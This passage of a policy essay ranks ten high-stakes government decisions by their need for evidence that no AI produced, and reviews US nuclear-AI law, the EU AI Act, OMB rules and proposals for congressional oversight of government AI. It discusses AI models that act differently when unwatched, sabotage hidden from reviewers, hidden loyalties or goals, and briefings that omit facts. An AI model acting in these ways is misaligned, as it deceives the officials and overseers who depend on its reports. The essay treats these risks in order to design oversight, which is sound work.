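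A ministry can check whether anyone has a stake in an AI's answer by asking who would gain if the answer changed. It shouldn't rely on an assistant's advice about whether to renew that assistant's contract, or whether the assistant's developer has broken competition law. An official with power over the supplier may also have a stake in the answer, which is harder to spot.

### Ten decisions

In the table, "need" combines the possible loss, irreversibility, motives to deceive, missing feedback and the AI's stake. "Room for a check" combines observability and time. The order is a matter of judgement. Decisions with the greatest need come first, but a decision ranks lower if it leaves little room for a check.

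| Decision | Need | Room for a check | Decisive fact | Best channel | Smallest useful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing or releasing a frontier AI model | Very high | Medium | Whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching | Outside inspectors with raw logs and tests that people score | 59 planted sabotage sessions, to see how many reach a human reader |
| Starting a war | Very high | Medium | What the other side has done or is preparing | Human sources, original documents and a blind analysis | A sealed answer from three analysts, and the original of every document the case relies on |
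| Certifying an election | High | High | Who won more votes | Paper ballots and a risk-limiting audit | About 300 ballots if the margin is 2% |
| Declaring emergency powers | High | Medium | Whether the attack, unrest or outbreak is as bad as reported | People on the spot who also report to the legislature | Calls to ten mayors or hospitals drawn by lot |
| Nuclear retaliation | Very high | Low | Whether missiles are on their way | Two kinds of sensor, with raw data going straight to officers | One display that no AI can alter |
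| Approving a drug | Medium | High | Whether patients in the trial had the reported results | Inspectors who compare the trial data with hospital records | 59 patient files drawn at random |
| A large acquisition | Medium | High | Whether the company's cash and customers exist | The buyer's own staff, who contact banks and customers | A call to each main bank and 20 random customers |
| A large payment | Medium | High | Whether an authorised person asked for it | A person who knows the requester | One call to a number from the company's directory |
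| Setting interest rates | Medium | Medium | Current inflation and employment | Price collectors and household surveys | 100 prices that staff collect again by hand each month |
| Routine procurement | Low | High | Whether the goods arrived at the agreed price | Stock counts and paper invoices | One delivery in 50, opened and counted |

The release of a frontier model ranks first mainly because the AI has a stake in the decision. Related models help to test the new one, the company wants to sell it, and sabotage could stay hidden for a long time. But a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, so anyone who cares most about irreversibility could reasonably rank the decision to go to war first.

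Emergency powers are an unusual case because the leader who receives the evidence may also have a motive to exaggerate it. A small check can expose a large exaggeration. If unrest had reached half of a country's districts, calls to ten districts chosen at random would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding none.

Nuclear retaliation comes fifth, although no other decision in the table could kill as many people so quickly. It ranks below starting a war because a leader with ten minutes to decide can't send anybody to look. Existing sensors have to do the checking, as they did during the NORAD alarms. Once those sensors work and officers can see their raw data, extra money would probably do more good if spent on forces that can survive a first strike, because those forces let the leader wait. A leader considering using nuclear weapons first usually has more time, so that decision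 belongs with starting a war.

A single large payment ranks above interest rates, even though rates affect every borrower in the country. A central bank can correct its mistake at a later meeting, and many people would dispute a badly wrong inflation number, because shops display their prices and banks, unions and retailers keep their own figures. The money from a payment may be gone within minutes, and a fraudster chooses the employee most likely to send it. Checking a payment by phone is also cheap. If a call costs $50 in staff time and always exposes a fraud, it pays for itself as long as more than one in 500,000 payments of $25 million is fraudulent.

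This ranking can change. Interest-rate decisions would move up if statistics offices kept losing price collectors and survey respondents. AI companies that borrow heavily to build data centres would also gain from lower rates, although so would any other large borrower. Procurement decisions would move up if the ministry were buying AI and had asked an AI to compare the bids.

### What the law requires

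Most rules on high-stakes AI require a person to make the decision, but very few require that person to have any evidence that didn't come from an AI.

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement rules out a machine that launches on its own, but a president who ordered a launch because an AI falsely reported an attack would still comply with it.

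The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in August 2022, when they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2026, the Trump administration also promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. An officer who examines the raw radar data would clearly meet this standard, but so might one who reads out an AI's summary of the data, because the nuclear powers haven't agreed on how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

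Congress adopted its own policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence act for 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how the weapons function or alter how the military validates commands, and a presidential decision to use the weapons must still require positive human actions. These conditions mainly protect the route from the president to the weapons. Evidence travels the other way, from the sensors to the president, and the policy allows AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision.

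A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but still let AI help choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. That would help people find errors afterwards, provided the AI couldn't alter the records. The act faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future" in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

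Other Democratic bills from 2026 mostly follow the same pattern. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes proposals for a responsible commander, senior approval for high-consequence actions and records that people can review later.

One bill, U.S. Congress' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would require a commander to verify each target of an AI-enabled weapon with a second source. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes this as a "non-AI source", but the bill only requires that the source be "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". A report that an AI wrote and a person lightly edited might therefore qualify. So might a drone picture that the same AI picked out of thousands.

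The requirement would lapse after five years, when armies will probably rely on AI more than they do now. The bill exempts missile defence, which makes sense because there is rarely time to check a second source. It would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress how far the new procedures have prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many of the prevented strikes would have hit the wrong target. Without that number, verification could appear to have only drawbacks.

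### Two people at one screen

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) comes close to requiring a second channel. It generally requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor, interpret and override them, and so that users stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, it also prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

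But if both people look at the same two photographs on the same screen, a misleading resemblance could easily fool both. The law doesn't require either of them to look at anything else, such as a passport or a fingerprint. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two-person rule also doesn't apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate for police, border, migration or asylum work, where somebody can lose their freedom because of a wrong match.

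American rules for government AI depend on how much an official relies on the output. The White House budget office (OMB) set the policy in its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). An AI use is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on things such as rights, health or safety, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). This definition could miss an AI that only chooses which reports an official reads, because the official's own memo would look like the basis for the decision. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026).

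*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven practices that agencies must follow for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Appeals come closest to an independent channel. If an agency's AI wrongly concludes that a woman no longer qualifies for a benefit, she can bring documents the AI has never seen. Appeals don't help when a briefing misleads officials about a neighbouring country's army, because that country can't appeal.

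An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices but has to publish the waiver. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the April 2026 deadline. Some had, some had reclassified their AI uses, and a few seemed to have missed it.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also tells agencies to write "Unbiased AI Principles" into their contracts for language models and to give users a way to report violations. User reports should catch obvious slant but will probably miss omissions.

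### Two proposals for government AI

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about leaders who abuse AI rather than leaders whom AI misleads. It points out that even a perfectly aligned AI would be catastrophic if it loyally served somebody staging a coup. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, some military commanders refused orders, which an army of obedient machines might not have done.

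Forethought wants Congress to write rules for military, intelligence, surveillance and policing AI into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which have to pass anyway. Agencies would log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body such as a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security AI, and whistleblowers on national security AI could talk to Congress. Civil-society groups would track orders and contracts and systematically request records.

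Logs would help most with the problem of leaders being misled, particularly if they also recorded what the AI left out, as Niu proposes. Automated flags are a weaker safeguard if an AI raises them, so auditors should also read some raw logs themselves.

Forethought also wants lawmakers and judges to use more AI so that they can keep up with an automated executive branch. This would let them examine far more material, but it wouldn't give them an independent view. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public, so a committee might check a Pentagon briefing with the same model that wrote it.

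The Foundation's own, narrower proposal is for Congress to set up an evaluator of frontier models in the GAO or in a new body with similar protection from the executive. Every institution now able to evaluate these models for the US government belongs to the executive branch, which also buys the models, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law. The Foundation expects the executive to check models carefully for bias towards a foreign power or the developer, but not for bias towards the president. A company might produce a model that favours the president without being ordered to, by anticipating what its most important customer likes.

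This argument about incentives is convincing, and it holds even if nobody has acted badly yet. But the evaluator would test only the adviser. A model with no hidden loyalty can still be wrong about the fuel reserves, so a minister would need somebody to check the tanks no matter how well the model had scored.

### Who should hold the channel

Somebody has to staff a channel, keep its records and decide who sees them. The executive has strong practical advantages because it already has officers abroad, satellites and secure telephones, and a minister in a crisis can't wait for a parliament to build its own spy service. But the Foundation's objection applies to evidence as well as to models, since a president who wants a war has little reason to protect the analysts most likely to argue against it.

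A legislature has its own budget and doesn't answer to the president. Forethought expects more oversight when different parties control the legislature and the presidency. Democrats who won the 2026 midterm elections have promised intense scrutiny of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500. But the opposition might leak only the findings that embarrass the government. Giving the same sealed evidence to the leaders of both parties would reduce that risk.

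Access is probably the bigger obstacle, since much of this work is classified. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that President Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with it on those requests. If AI suppliers comply, the White House may learn what Congress is looking for before Congress gets an answer.

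Caputo explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the arrangement that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A new independent agency therefore no longer looks like a way to avoid choosing between the president and Congress. This strengthens the case for the GAO, which is part of the legislative branch.

Caputo would give the courts a larger role. Agencies would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they used in a decision. Judges would defer to an agency if it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency could reuse one audit across many decisions, so oversight wouldn't have to grow as fast as the caseload. This should work reasonably well for licences and benefits, where somebody can sue, but much less well for a war, because the court would usually hear the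 case after the attack. Judges would also still need some evidence from elsewhere, because the agency would be responsible for the audit they were reviewing.

Universities, journalists and non-profit groups depend least on the government. The Foundation wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, without waiting for Congress. But it also describes an experiment in which auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. A team that could only question the model failed. Outside researchers can usually only question a model, so if they found no secret loyalty, that would be poor evidence that it had none. They are better placed to check public facts, such as prices or pollution.

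No single holder suits all ten decisions. Because the executive has the people and equipment, it can collect most of the evidence, as long as someone who doesn't benefit from the decision keeps a copy and can order a check. For an election, observers from all the parties can watch the audit. For a war, the analysts could send their sealed answer to the intelligence committee and the minister at the same time. For emergency powers, the parliament's own staff should make the ten calls, using a list of phone numbers that they compiled before the emergency and that the government can't edit.
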